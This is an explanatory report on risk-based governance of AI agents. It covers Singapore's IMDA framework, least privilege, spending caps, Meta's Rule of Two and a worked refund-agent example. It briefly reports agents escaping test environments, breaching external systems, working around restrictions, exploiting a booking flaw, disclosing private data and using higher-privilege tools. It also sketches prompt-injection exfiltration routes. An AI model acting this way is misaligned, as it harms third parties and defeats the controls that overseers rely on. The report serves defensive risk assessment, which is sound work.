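# Risk-Based Governance of AI Agents: Limits Set Before Deployment and Assessment Scaled to Autonomy

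## What AI agents are and how frameworks describe their risk

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. While a chatbot can answer a question about train times, an agent can look up the times, buy the ticket and enter the journey in a calendar. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and run office processes. Since 2025, several institutions have published guidance on the risks. Much of it recommends working out what could go wrong before the agent goes into use, restricting what it can do, and examining it more closely the more independently it acts. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote one of the most detailed examples, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), or the Singapore framework.

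Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which depends on how much the user can hand over. Anthropic's requires the language model to direct its own process and its own use of tools. A program that handles a request in a fixed series of steps might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus and instead lists common features, which are some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal the user has set. Some users are also unclear about what agents do. In a study by Shome and colleagues, cited in *Defining AI Agents*, some people misunderstood when they had to take over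 from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

### The parts of an agent

Booking a gym class illustrates the parts of an AI agent. The model, typically a large language model, processes the request and determines what to do next. The developer writes its instructions in advance, setting out the agent's role and constraints, such as booking only classes that the membership covers. Memory holds information from earlier sessions, such as the user's preference for evening classes. Most current models can also plan, which here means listing the steps: check the timetable, check the user's calendar, reserve a place and confirm.

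The agent also needs tools to book anything. A tool is software that an agent can call to read, write, pay, send or otherwise act on other systems. This agent needs at least the timetable, the booking system and the calendar. One agent can also call another as a tool. Protocols, which are standard formats for exchanging messages, connect agents to their tools and to each other.

The remaining parts, controls and logging, are meant to keep the agent safe and reliable. IMDA distinguishes several kinds of control. Access controls restrict what the agent may see, use or change, for example by giving it a login that reaches only the user's own account. Guardrails are automatic checks that look for unsafe instructions or suspicious actions and can stop them. Human approval requires a person to accept an action, such as a payment, before the agent carries it out. Logging records what the agent did.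 IMDA added controls and logging to its list of core components only in the framework's second published version, after companies had commented on the first.

The Straits Times reported in *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* (October 2026) that an agent in Australia, asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. The request was ordinary, but the way the agent carried it out harmed a stranger.

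### Action-space, autonomy and capability

The Singapore framework separates two of the properties that people often leave unspecified when they call an agent "powerful" or "autonomous." Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides how to act without human involvement.

An agent's action-space depends mostly on which systems it can reach and whether it can only read from them or also write to them. It may be confined to a sandbox (an isolated environment where its actions don't affect other systems), or it may have access to the organisation's internal systems or to outside services. IMDA singles out the "computer use" agent, whose main tool is an ordinary computer and browser. Because it can click, scroll and type, this agent can reach nearly anything a person could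 from the same screen, so its action-space is very large even though it has few tools.

An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent told to use its own judgement has many more decisions to make than one that follows a detailed standard procedure. Human involvement can range from approving every action to only observing, and several published scales divide this range into levels.

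The two properties can vary separately. IMDA illustrates this with a software engineering agent in four versions:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files, but needs approval to read a particular file; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with human approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
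| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes independently |

The agent at the bottom left works alone, but it cannot change anything, so the worst it can do directly is produce a wrong diagnosis. The agent at the top right could in principle do a great deal of damage, and its safety depends on the procedure or on the attention of whoever approves its steps. A rule based only on autonomy would flag the first agent but not the second.

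IMDA takes the distinction from the World Economic Forum (2025), which uses "authority" for action-space. The Forum compares a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy, low authority and a fairly simple environment, with a personal digital assistant, which may span several systems, read sensitive data and act in its owner's name. It concludes that the assistant needs much more scrutiny. The Forum also treats autonomy and authority as design choices rather than inherent properties of the system. This matters for governance because the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to use, can place the same model in any of the four cells above.

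A third property is capability, which is what an agent can accomplish when it tries, regardless of what it is permitted to do alone. (IMDA also uses "capabilities" to mean action-space.) If a developer gives the gym-booking agent a stronger model, its capability rises but its tools, permissions and instructions stay the same. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, has measured a steady exponential rise in the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human would need. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its test suite from 14 to 31. By October 2026 The Straits Times was describing agents that carry out tasks with minimal human supervision, including OpenAI agents that had escaped their testing environment and breached the software repository Hugging Face to complete a task.

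METR uses "autonomous capabilities" to mean what is called capability above, not how much freedom a deployer has granted. On paper, an agent's action-space follows from its tools and permissions, but in practice it can also depend on the agent's capability. The Australian gym agent took an action that was available only because it had found a flaw in somebody else's software. A sufficiently capable agent can therefore have a larger action-space than its deployer believes, and the deployer will not find the difference by listing the agent's permissions.

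### Risk and residual risk

IMDA defines risk as a function of a harm's likelihood and impact, but prescribes no formula for combining them. The distinction between action-space and autonomy roughly maps onto this definition. IMDA treats the scope of an agent's actions as a factor in impact, since an agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it. It treats autonomy as a factor in likelihood, reasoning that an agent with more freedom to choose its steps behaves less predictably and so has more room for error.

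The fit is imperfect because IMDA lists access to external systems under both impact and likelihood. An agent with such access can leak data to outsiders or overload their systems, which raises the impact of a failure. It also reads material that outsiders control, which raises the likelihood of failure by exposing the agent to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or message are meant to make it act against its user's wishes. Autonomy, which IMDA lists only under likelihood, arguably affects both as well, since an error that nobody interrupts can continue through many more steps, making damage both more likely and larger.

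Residual risk is the risk that remains after the deployer has applied limits and safeguards. Suppose the gym agent's login reaches only its user's account, and the user must confirm every payment. The agent could still make a booking for the wrong Thursday. IMDA says some risk always remains, however carefully an organisation chooses its uses and sets its limits, and asks the organisation to judge whether that risk is tolerable. The deployer decides how much risk is tolerable, so two companies could apply the framework faithfully to the same agent and reach opposite decisions.

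### Five kinds of harm

IMDA names five harmful outcomes. Erroneous actions are mistakes, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date or writing flawed code. Their seriousness depends on the setting, since a wrongly dated medical appointment can affect a patient's health. Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's permitted scope, such as skipping a required approval. Biased or unfair actions treat groups of people differently without good reason, for example in hiring, choosing suppliers or paying out grants. Data breaches expose or alter sensitive data, either because an attacker has manipulated the agent or because the agent failed to recognise the data as sensitive. Finally, an agent can disrupt connected systems, for example by deleting a live service's code or flooding an outside system with requests.

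A single incident can fall under more than one heading. The Straits Times reported that Meta's Muse agent gave out the home address of a man in Canada who was selling something on Facebook Marketplace, and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without his knowledge. The agent disclosed personal data and probably also took an unauthorised action.

Most of the underlying faults existed before agents did. IMDA stresses that agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and of language models, including bias, data leakage and hallucination (false statements presented as fact). When a model acts instead of answering, these faults can affect its actions. A user may notice that a chatbot has given the wrong time for a class before setting out, but an agent that makes the same mistake has already reserved the place and perhaps paid for it. A hallucination in the agent's plan, or in the values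 it passes to a tool, can lead it to change a record incorrectly. Prompt injection, which might make a chatbot write something foolish, can make an agent with access to private files send them to the attacker.

An agent's errors can also spread further, through later steps of a task. In IMDA's supply chain example, an agent hallucinates one inventory figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Agents work so fast that people struggle to catch a bad action before it does harm. People asked to watch continuously can also tire of alerts or develop automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much.

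Groups of agents add to the risk. Two agents on the same task may interpret the user's intention differently and take conflicting actions. Rival firms' pricing agents might observe one another and gradually raise prices without being told to collude, which researchers have already studied in simpler pricing algorithms. IMDA warns that testing each agent separately cannot predict everything a group will do, though it considers whether such systems bring truly different risks to be still under study.

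### The main frameworks and their status

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action*, written with the consultancy Capgemini and published on 27 November 2025, classifies agents by role, autonomy, predictability and context, and proposes proportionate safeguards. It reported that 82% of executives planned to adopt agents within one to three years. The Forum published a follow-up playbook, also titled *AI Agents in Action*, in May 2026.

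Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026. IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (the Berkeley profile). According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, the profile extends the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, to systems that plan and act with reduced oversight.

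The Berkeley framework covers a wider range of risks than IMDA's. According to PPC Land, it includes misuse by malicious actors and loss of control, which covers agents that undermine attempts to shut them down or that acquire resources and spread on their own. IMDA's five harms describe what a deployer would see when its own agent malfunctions. An agent that broke out of its test environment would presumably count as "unauthorised action", the same category as one that failed to request a required signature. IMDA's shorter list is probably enough to start with for a company automating its helpdesk, but it is less adequate for anyone running very capable agents.

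The Singapore framework has four parts, according to the digital ministry's launch notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026): assessing and bounding risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls and processes, and enabling end users to act responsibly. In the first part, IMDA asks organisations to choose suitable uses and set limits at the planning stage.

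Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the law firm Bird & Bird published the day after the launch. The member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the "voluntary code" into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its reply on 6 May, MDDI (2026) described the framework as guidance and did not say what would trigger that change. It said it would keep watching how sectors deploy agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

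The ministry has since repeated the underlying principle. In August, MDDI (2026) told parliament that controls should be proportionate to a system's risks and autonomy. In October, after an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian national healthcare database, the minister, Josephine Teo, said that limits should reflect how sensitive the data and systems are, how much autonomy the agent has, and how severe and remediable the harm would be. The Business Times also quoted her colleague Tan Kiat How as saying that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks to account for agents' increased autonomy (*Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026).

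## Judging an agent's risk before it is deployed

A company can start assessing an agent before anyone has built it, because much of the risk comes from the job the agent will do. IMDA asks organisations to weigh the risks of a proposed use against its benefits, and lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be and five that affect how likely one is. The list is open-ended and has no weights or pass mark.

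In this invented example, a retailer wants an agent to deal with refund requests. The agent reads orders, grants refunds and emails customers. It handles 100 requests a day, averaging $40 each, and wrongly grants 1% of them. No employee checks a refund before the agent pays it.

### The ten factors

| Factor | What IMDA considers | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Domain and use | How much error the work tolerates, and how many important processes rely on the agent | Handles money, which calls for accuracy, but supports only one process |
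| Sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data, especially if the agent's memory keeps it between sessions | Sees names, addresses and purchases |
| External systems | Whether the agent could leak data to outside systems or overload them | Sends emails outside the company |
| Scope of actions | Reading data or also changing it; few tools or many | Pays out money, but has only a few tools |
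| Reversibility | How easily someone can undo the agent's changes | Nobody can recall a sent email, and the retailer would have to ask customers to return money |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | Following a set procedure or using its own judgement | Decides for itself whether a request fits the refund policy |
| Task complexity | The number of steps and the analysis each one needs | Few steps, but some complaints are hard to judge |
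| External systems | Exposure to outside material, and who maintains it | Reads messages that any customer can write |
| Outside providers | How well the organisation can see into and control an agent that another company supplies or runs | Depends on whether the retailer builds the agent or buys it |
| System complexity | Several agents, feedback loops, or a combination of the factors above | A single agent |

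External systems appear in both halves of the table, and the refund agent needs a separate answer for each. Its outgoing emails could reveal one customer's address to another, and incoming messages could contain a prompt injection. An assessor who uses the same answer for both will probably miss one of these risks.

Autonomy is listed only as a factor in likelihood, but it can also increase the refund agent's impact. Suppose the agent misreads a new returns policy. An employee who reads every decision might catch the mistake after one refund, but without that review the agent can repeat it until someone looks at the accounts.

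A single rating for the whole agent can also hide differences between its actions. Dayos, a Singapore company in one of IMDA's case studies, assessed each type of request separately before it launched an agent for internal IT support. It asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The retailer could ask the same questions about its agent, and would find that looking up an order is much safer than paying a refund or writing to a customer.

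### Expected loss and a bad day

The refund agent's expected loss, meaning its average loss over many days, is simple to calculate:

100 requests × 1% × $40 = $40 a day

That is about $14,600 a year. If an employee would need five minutes for each request, the agent also saves more than eight hours of work a day, so this figure makes the decision look easy.

The average doesn't show how the mistakes are spread across days. If the mistakes are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, the agent makes none on about 37% of days and exactly one on another 37%. On roughly one day in 290, it makes five or more, which together cost $200 or a little more.

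Now suppose the agent makes no mistakes on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day, fraudsters find wording that fools it, and it wrongly grants all 100 requests. The error rate is still 1% and the expected loss is still $40 a day, but the bad day costs $4,000. If the fraudsters sent 1,000 requests that day, the loss would be $40,000.

*Belief at Risk* (2026), a paper on measuring the risk of AI agents, calls expected loss "useful but incomplete" and adds a measure of rare, large losses, known as the tail. One common measure is the average loss on the worst 1% of days. For the refund agent, this is about $176 if mistakes are independent and $4,000 if they all happen together.

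Linked mistakes are a realistic worry because the same model handles every request, so whatever misleads it once can mislead it again. The Korean outlet Digital Today reported that a drinks maker's AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. In the same report, an IBM vice-president described a customer service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. These anecdotes don't show how often such failures happen, but they do show that a deployer shouldn't assume without a reason that mistakes are independent.

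The $40 also covers only money wrongly paid out, not customers the agent wrongly refuses or personal data it sends to the wrong person.

### Threat modelling and taint tracing

The ten factors describe an agent's situation but not how someone would attack it. IMDA recommends supplementing them with threat modelling, in which assessors work through the specific ways an attacker could compromise a system: what the attacker can reach, what they would do first, and what that would let them do next. The three common threats to agents that IMDA names are planting false information in an agent's memory, getting it to misuse its tools, and gaining permissions the attacker should not have. A threat model of the refund agent might include a customer who claims a manager has already approved the payment.

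Taint tracing is a more mechanical method for complicated systems. The assessor labels data as untrusted, or "tainted", if an outsider could have written it, and maps every route it could take through the system. Anything the system produces from tainted data counts as tainted too. The assessor then looks for places where tainted data reaches an action that matters.

For the refund agent, the shortest route runs from the customer's message to the model and then to the refund tool. A less obvious route begins with the delivery note that a customer types at checkout, which the retailer stores in its own order database. Any instructions the customer hid in the note would reach the agent when it next opened the order. An assessor working from the list of factors might well record the database as internal and trusted because it belongs to the retailer. By tracing the route, the retailer can also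 see where it could put a check, for example between the model and the refund tool.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published *Securing Agentic AI* in June 2026 after a public consultation. The document gives more detailed advice on mapping agents' workflows in this way, with examples covering coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

Both methods identify possible routes to harm but don't estimate how often anyone will use them. They also focus on attackers, so they could easily miss cases where the agent misunderstands an honest customer's unusual complaint.

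### Starting from what the agent can do

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, call threat modelling "highly complex", especially for developers without security training. Their alternative is the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. The framework gives developers a ready-made list of risks to look up.

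ARC uses "capabilities" for the actions a system can carry out on its own with its tools and resources, which is close to what IMDA calls action-space. It lists 13 of them, including running code, searching the internet and making business transactions. The assessment has four steps:

1. The developer identifies which of the 13 capabilities the agent has.
2. The developer looks up the risks of each capability in a register, together with risks from the agent's components (such as its model and memory) and its design (such as its access controls). The draft register contains 46 risks.
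3. The organisation rates each risk's impact and likelihood on five-point scales, and sets aside those below a threshold it has chosen.
4. The developer adopts or adapts the controls that the register recommends for the remaining risks.

Every risk in the register needs a source, a failure mode and a resulting harm. There are three failure modes: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or one of its tools breaks down. This is meant to turn a general worry about, say, internet access into a statement a developer can act on.

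The refund agent has at least three of the capabilities: official communication, business transactions, and file and data management. The register lists eight risks under these. The agent might promise a customer something the retailer won't honour, make a payment beyond its authority, or expose the credentials it uses to pay. The suggested controls for transactions include having the agent ask for confirmation first, and letting it only propose a payment while a separate program carries it out.

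ARC therefore gives the retailer something closer to a list of things to fix. It also covers points the retailer might miss using IMDA's factors, such as whether customers will think a person wrote the emails. But Khoo and colleagues do not include reversibility among their suggested criteria for impact, although it is one of the most important facts about a refund. IMDA's factors seem better suited to deciding whether to go ahead, and ARC to working out what the agent would need first, so a retailer could reasonably use both.

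The number of risks that remain after the third step depends partly on how cautious the organisation is. In one of the paper's two worked examples, a hypothetical research assistant has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the threshold. In the other, a coding tool has 48, of which 25 pass, partly because Khoo and colleagues gave the company a lower threshold.

The figures in the research assistant example are also inconsistent. The main text refers to risks numbered 53 and 54, though the register stops at 46, and the appendix marks 9 risks as relevant in a table of 28 entries. This looks like an editing slip from a revision of the register, but it makes the example a poor guide for a company checking its own work. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

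### When a fixed workflow is better

An assessment can end with a decision not to use an agent at all. IMDA notes that a deterministic workflow, which follows fixed rules and gives the same result for the same input, may suit some uses better. In its case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent used through chat apps, IMDA advises organisations not to run the software as supplied in critical systems, including those that handle financial transactions. That would rule out using it for refunds without substantial changes.

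The retailer could write a simple workflow that refunds the price on the receipt if the warehouse has scanned the returned item within 30 days of purchase, and sends every other case to an employee. Nobody can get a refund by writing a persuasive message, because the workflow doesn't read messages. It can still make mistakes, for example when someone returns an empty box, but the retailer can list in advance every condition under which it will pay.

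The retailer should therefore count only the benefits the agent adds beyond the fixed rules. Suppose the rules settle 70 of the 100 daily requests. The other 30 take an employee five minutes each, so an agent could save at most two and a half hours a day. Those 30 are also the harder cases, such as damaged or missing parcels, so the agent's error rate on them would probably be higher than 1%.

A middle option is to combine fixed rules with some autonomy, which IMDA says most agents in businesses already do. A language model could read the complaint and sort it into a category, and fixed rules could then determine whether to pay. A misleading complaint could still end up in the wrong category, but it could not trigger a payment that the rules forbid.

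### Where the likelihoods come from

All the sums above depend on the 1% error rate, which was made up for the example. A real retailer with a new agent would have no record of the agent's mistakes in service, so it would have to get an error rate from somewhere else.

One source of likelihood estimates is other people's experience. In their examples, Khoo and colleagues give prompt injection through websites the top likelihood score because several real cases have demonstrated it and the attacker needs no access to the system. They give accidental deletion of data four out of five, though they describe it as relatively rare and not easily reproduced. A deployer can learn from these scores that something can happen, and perhaps how easily, but cannot get a rate from them to use in calculating expected loss.

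Testing can give a better estimate of an agent's risk. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases of clinical auditing, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question about their care. It looked for the rule that sent the fewest answers to a clinician while still meeting a reliability target, then checked that rule on held-back cases. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy when working alone, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and the other only 29.6%. Error rates alone therefore aren't enough to compare two agents, because it also matters whether people can tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

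The retailer could run a similar test on past refund requests. If the agent handled 300 of them without wrongly granting any, the retailer could be about 95% confident that the rate of wrongly granted requests was below 1%, provided that mistakes were independent and future requests resembled the old ones. But 300 requests are only three days' work, and a three-day sample would have about a 97% chance of missing a fault that occurs on one day in 100. The old requests also came from people writing to employees, and customers may write differently once they learn what persuades the agent.

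Near misses can be more informative than a count of failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a forecasting method that scores how close a model comes to failing on each test task, then uses a small set of scores to estimate the worst result over many more tasks. That estimate is closer to what the retailer needs to know about a bad day. However, the method assumes that test tasks and real tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution, and fraudsters who share a successful trick would break that assumption.

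When testing can't provide a reliable estimate of risk, an organisation can still use a range instead of a single guess. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes breaking a harmful scenario into parts, having experts estimate each one, and combining their estimates through many random simulations to produce a distribution of possible losses. Even without a simulation, if the retailer's experts thought the error rate could be from 0.2% to 5%, the expected loss would range from $8 to $200 a day. The range still depends on judgement, but it shows whoever approves the agent how uncertain the estimate is.

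IMDA accepts that organisations cannot foresee every risk and recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. Giving the refund agent only ten requests a day at first would provide evidence from real use while keeping most losses small. However, collecting 300 cases this way would take 30 days, while a test on old requests could cover that many at once.

The retailer can assess much of the agent's potential impact more confidently than its error rate. It can find out which records the agent can open, how much the refund tool can pay and whether it could recover the money. But the agent as described so far has no cap on the size or number of its refunds, so the retailer cannot calculate the most it could lose in a day.

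## Limiting in advance what an agent can do

The retailer can limit its losses by building two caps into the refund tool, one of $100 per refund and one of $6,000 per day. Refunds on an ordinary day total at most $4,000, so the daily cap leaves some room for busy days. Even if every refund in a day were wrong, the retailer would lose no more than $6,000 in refunds. This maximum doesn't depend on the agent's error rate, so the cap is useful for a new agent whose error rate nobody knows.

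IMDA also has practical reasons for setting limits early. Agents can act faster than people can review their actions, some of those actions can't be undone, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. If the retailer had someone watch each refund, it would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

The caps limit only unusually large losses. The expected loss stays at $40 a day, because ordinary mistakes fall well below both caps. Even if the agent wrongly granted all 100 requests on a bad day, the caps wouldn't reduce the $4,000 loss. If fraudsters sent 1,000 requests, the caps would hold the loss to $6,000 instead of $40,000. Honest customers would then have to wait for their refunds, and the loss could still reach $42,000 if nobody fixed the problem for a week.

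Separate caps also add up, so ten copies of the agent, each with its own $6,000 cap, could lose $60,000 in a day. The retailer could prevent this by having the payment system keep one running total for all ten. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines a wider version of the problem, in which permissions held by several agents combine across an organisation. For example, one agent might be able to read customer files and another to email outsiders. If the two can exchange messages, together they can send those files to outsiders.

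A cap on refunds does not prevent an agent from leaking customer records. An agent that can open every order could email thousands of home addresses to a fraudster without paying any refunds, so the retailer needs a separate limit on what the agent can do with customer data.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company in one of IMDA's case studies, limits both the money and the data its payroll agent can handle. Before each monthly payroll run, the company's human resources director issues the agent a digital credential. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't permit. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes, so an attacker who took over the agent would find no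 bank details in its context.

### Tools, autonomy and area of impact

IMDA recommends three kinds of limit. The first applies the principle of least privilege, giving an agent access only to the tools and systems its task needs. For example, a coding assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation may not need to search the whole web. IMDA also suggests dividing agents by function, so that an agent answering IT questions has no access to personnel files.

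Least privilege is a long-standing principle of computer security. According to *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), authority should be minimal, explicitly granted and available only when needed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is harder to achieve with agents because their flexibility makes them valuable, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad access from the start. The paper names five levels at which developers should apply the principle. The right-hand column shows how the retailer might do so.

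| Level | What the developer limits | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | Order lookup, refunds and email, but no web browser |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No refund until the agent has looked up the order |
| Argument | The values the agent passes to the tool | At most $100, paid only to the card used for the purchase |
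| Data | How much the tool returns | Items and prices, but not the home address |
| Delegation | What another agent may do on its behalf | A translation agent can read the message but cannot pay |

If a retailer applied only the first row, its agent would be limited to three tools, but it could still use one of them to pay any amount to anyone.

The second kind of limit restricts autonomy. Companies already use standard operating procedures to make employees' work more consistent, and IMDA suggests giving agents similar procedures instead of letting them define every step. The refund agent might have to look up the order, check that the item has arrived at the warehouse, compare the request with the policy and then decide. It would still judge whether a complaint met the policy, but it couldn't skip the warehouse check, even if the customer sounded upset.

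The third kind limits the area of impact, meaning how far damage can spread when something goes wrong. IMDA recommends running agents in isolated environments with limited network and data access, especially for risky work such as executing code. It also asks organisations to prepare a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. For the refund agent, the surest way would be to cancel its access to the refund tool, which works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop.

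### Enforcing limits outside the prompt

A check inside the refund tool can enforce the retailer's $100 limit by rejecting any larger refund, whatever the customer writes. The retailer could instead put "never refund more than $100" in the agent's instructions, and the agent would probably follow it most of the time. But the agent's model processes that sentence along with everything else it reads, including customers' messages, and a clever message might lead it to make an exception.

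For this reason, IMDA prefers deterministic limits. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organisation should block the tool instead of telling the agent to avoid it. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) on OpenClaw warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions in a prompt, and recommends that the system also enforce human approval. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that authorisation controls must keep working when agents are mistaken or misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what people intended.

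Some experimental evidence supports taking unnecessary tools away from agents. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could do the job, three of which had more privilege than it required. The researchers also made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. Six of the models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks even though a lower-privilege one was still available. The better models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did so in fewer than 10%.

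The problem got worse when tools failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but in 35 tasks it used one after trying two safer tools. Yang and colleagues found that prompt instructions gave only limited help once tools began to fail. The models had permission to use all six tools, so they broke no rule, and a person might also try something more powerful after two failures. Newer models may also be more careful. Still, a deployer who grants a powerful tool as a backup should expect the agent to use it.

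Limits outside the prompt can fail too. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Anthropic's models worked around restrictions. The cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In response, the company cut live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards were reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

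The retailer's $6,000 maximum therefore holds only if the refund tool has no flaw that lets the agent exceed it. IMDA recommends testing restrictions by attempting forbidden actions, since another setting may override a network rule that looks correct. The retailer could ask the agent for a $101 refund, then for a $150 refund in two parts. The second test might show that the limit should apply to each order instead of each payment.

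Fixed rules also can't cover everything. A refund tool can check an amount, but not whether a complaint is honest or an email is insulting. IMDA accepts that another model may be the best safeguard against harms that are hard to define, such as offensive content. It recommends more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple test for limiting the damage from prompt injection, which the company calls an unsolved weakness in all language models. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

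- **A:** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing hidden instructions (A), collects private messages from the user's inbox (B) and sends them to the attacker (C). The attack needs all three steps, so the developer can stop it by removing any one. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or ask the user to check each draft before it goes out. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in one session should not work autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

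The refund agent has all three. To remove A, the retailer could make customers choose a reason from a menu and hide the delivery notes they write at checkout from the agent. Removing B would leave the agent with nothing to do, because both the orders and the refund tool are sensitive. To remove C, the retailer could let the agent only recommend refunds and have an employee or a fixed set of rules decide. Removing either A or C would make the agent more like the fixed workflow it was supposed to improve on.

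Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. It could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The order matters because instructions the agent picked up on the web may still be in its context when it reaches the private data.

The rule is easy to remember and to check at the design stage, but it addresses only one kind of risk. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without thinking. An internal coding agent that reads only trusted material satisfies the rule but could still delete a database by accident. The rule also ignores scale, since an agent that can pay out $5 and one that can pay out $5 million both have property C. Developers therefore still need caps and least privilege, which Meta says the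 rule supplements.

### Identity and permissions

A company can enforce an agent's permissions only if its systems can identify which agent is acting and on whose behalf. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and linking that identity to a person, department or supervising agent for accountability. The company should keep these identities in one central system so it can find agents it no longer needs and remove their access. If the refund agent used an employee's login, its refunds would be recorded as the employee's, and the retailer couldn't block the agent without locking out the employee too.

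IMDA says an agent's authority should normally be narrow, last for a limited time or session, and not be transferable to others. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have. Otherwise, an employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll, for example, could get around that restriction by asking an agent.

That rule sets only an upper limit. By default, OpenClaw inherits all the privileges of the account that installs it, so it can open any file its user can unless someone turns on sandboxing. It has no more access than its user, but far more than it needs to arrange a meeting.

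The refund agent is a less obvious case because its users are customers, who have no authority to pay themselves refunds. The agent must use the retailer's authority to act on a customer's request. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into misusing that authority. The retailer could reduce this risk by dividing the agent's permissions. The agent would read orders with only the access of the customer it is serving, so it couldn't reveal anyone else's address, which would supply the missing limit on leaked records. The agent would pay refunds with the retailer's authority, within the two caps.

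Current identity systems do not handle all of this well. IMDA notes that they usually grant fixed permissions, while an agent may need different ones from one step to the next. They also tend to treat each login as belonging to one person, but an agent may serve several. OpenClaw, for example, may accept instructions from anyone in a shared channel. If an agent in a team's chat channel has the permissions of both a manager and an intern, it could show the intern the manager's files. When agents create further agents, it also becomes hard to trace whose authority the last one is using.

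Developers are working on these gaps, for example by adding OAuth 2.1, an established standard for granting access, to a protocol that connects agents to tools. Other systems try to infer the exact permissions each task needs from the user's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that these requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests for more access than the user intended.

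### OCBC, MSD and OpenClaw

The Singapore bank OCBC relies mainly on limiting its agents' autonomy. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, uses agents to read documents such as tax filings and company reports, then draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting information or checking a draft, and starts only when a set workflow triggers it. No agent can decide whether to accept a customer. The main remaining danger is that a memo is wrong but convincing, so catching errors depends on how carefully people review it.

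The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, limits the area of impact of agents that come with other companies' software. By default, these agents can act only within their own vendor's platform. MSD reasons that vendors test agents on their own products but may not have tested every action across several platforms. A faulty agent could still do damage inside its own platform, but it would have no direct route to the rest of MSD's systems. (MSD also sorts agents into five levels of agency, which determine how closely it reviews them.)

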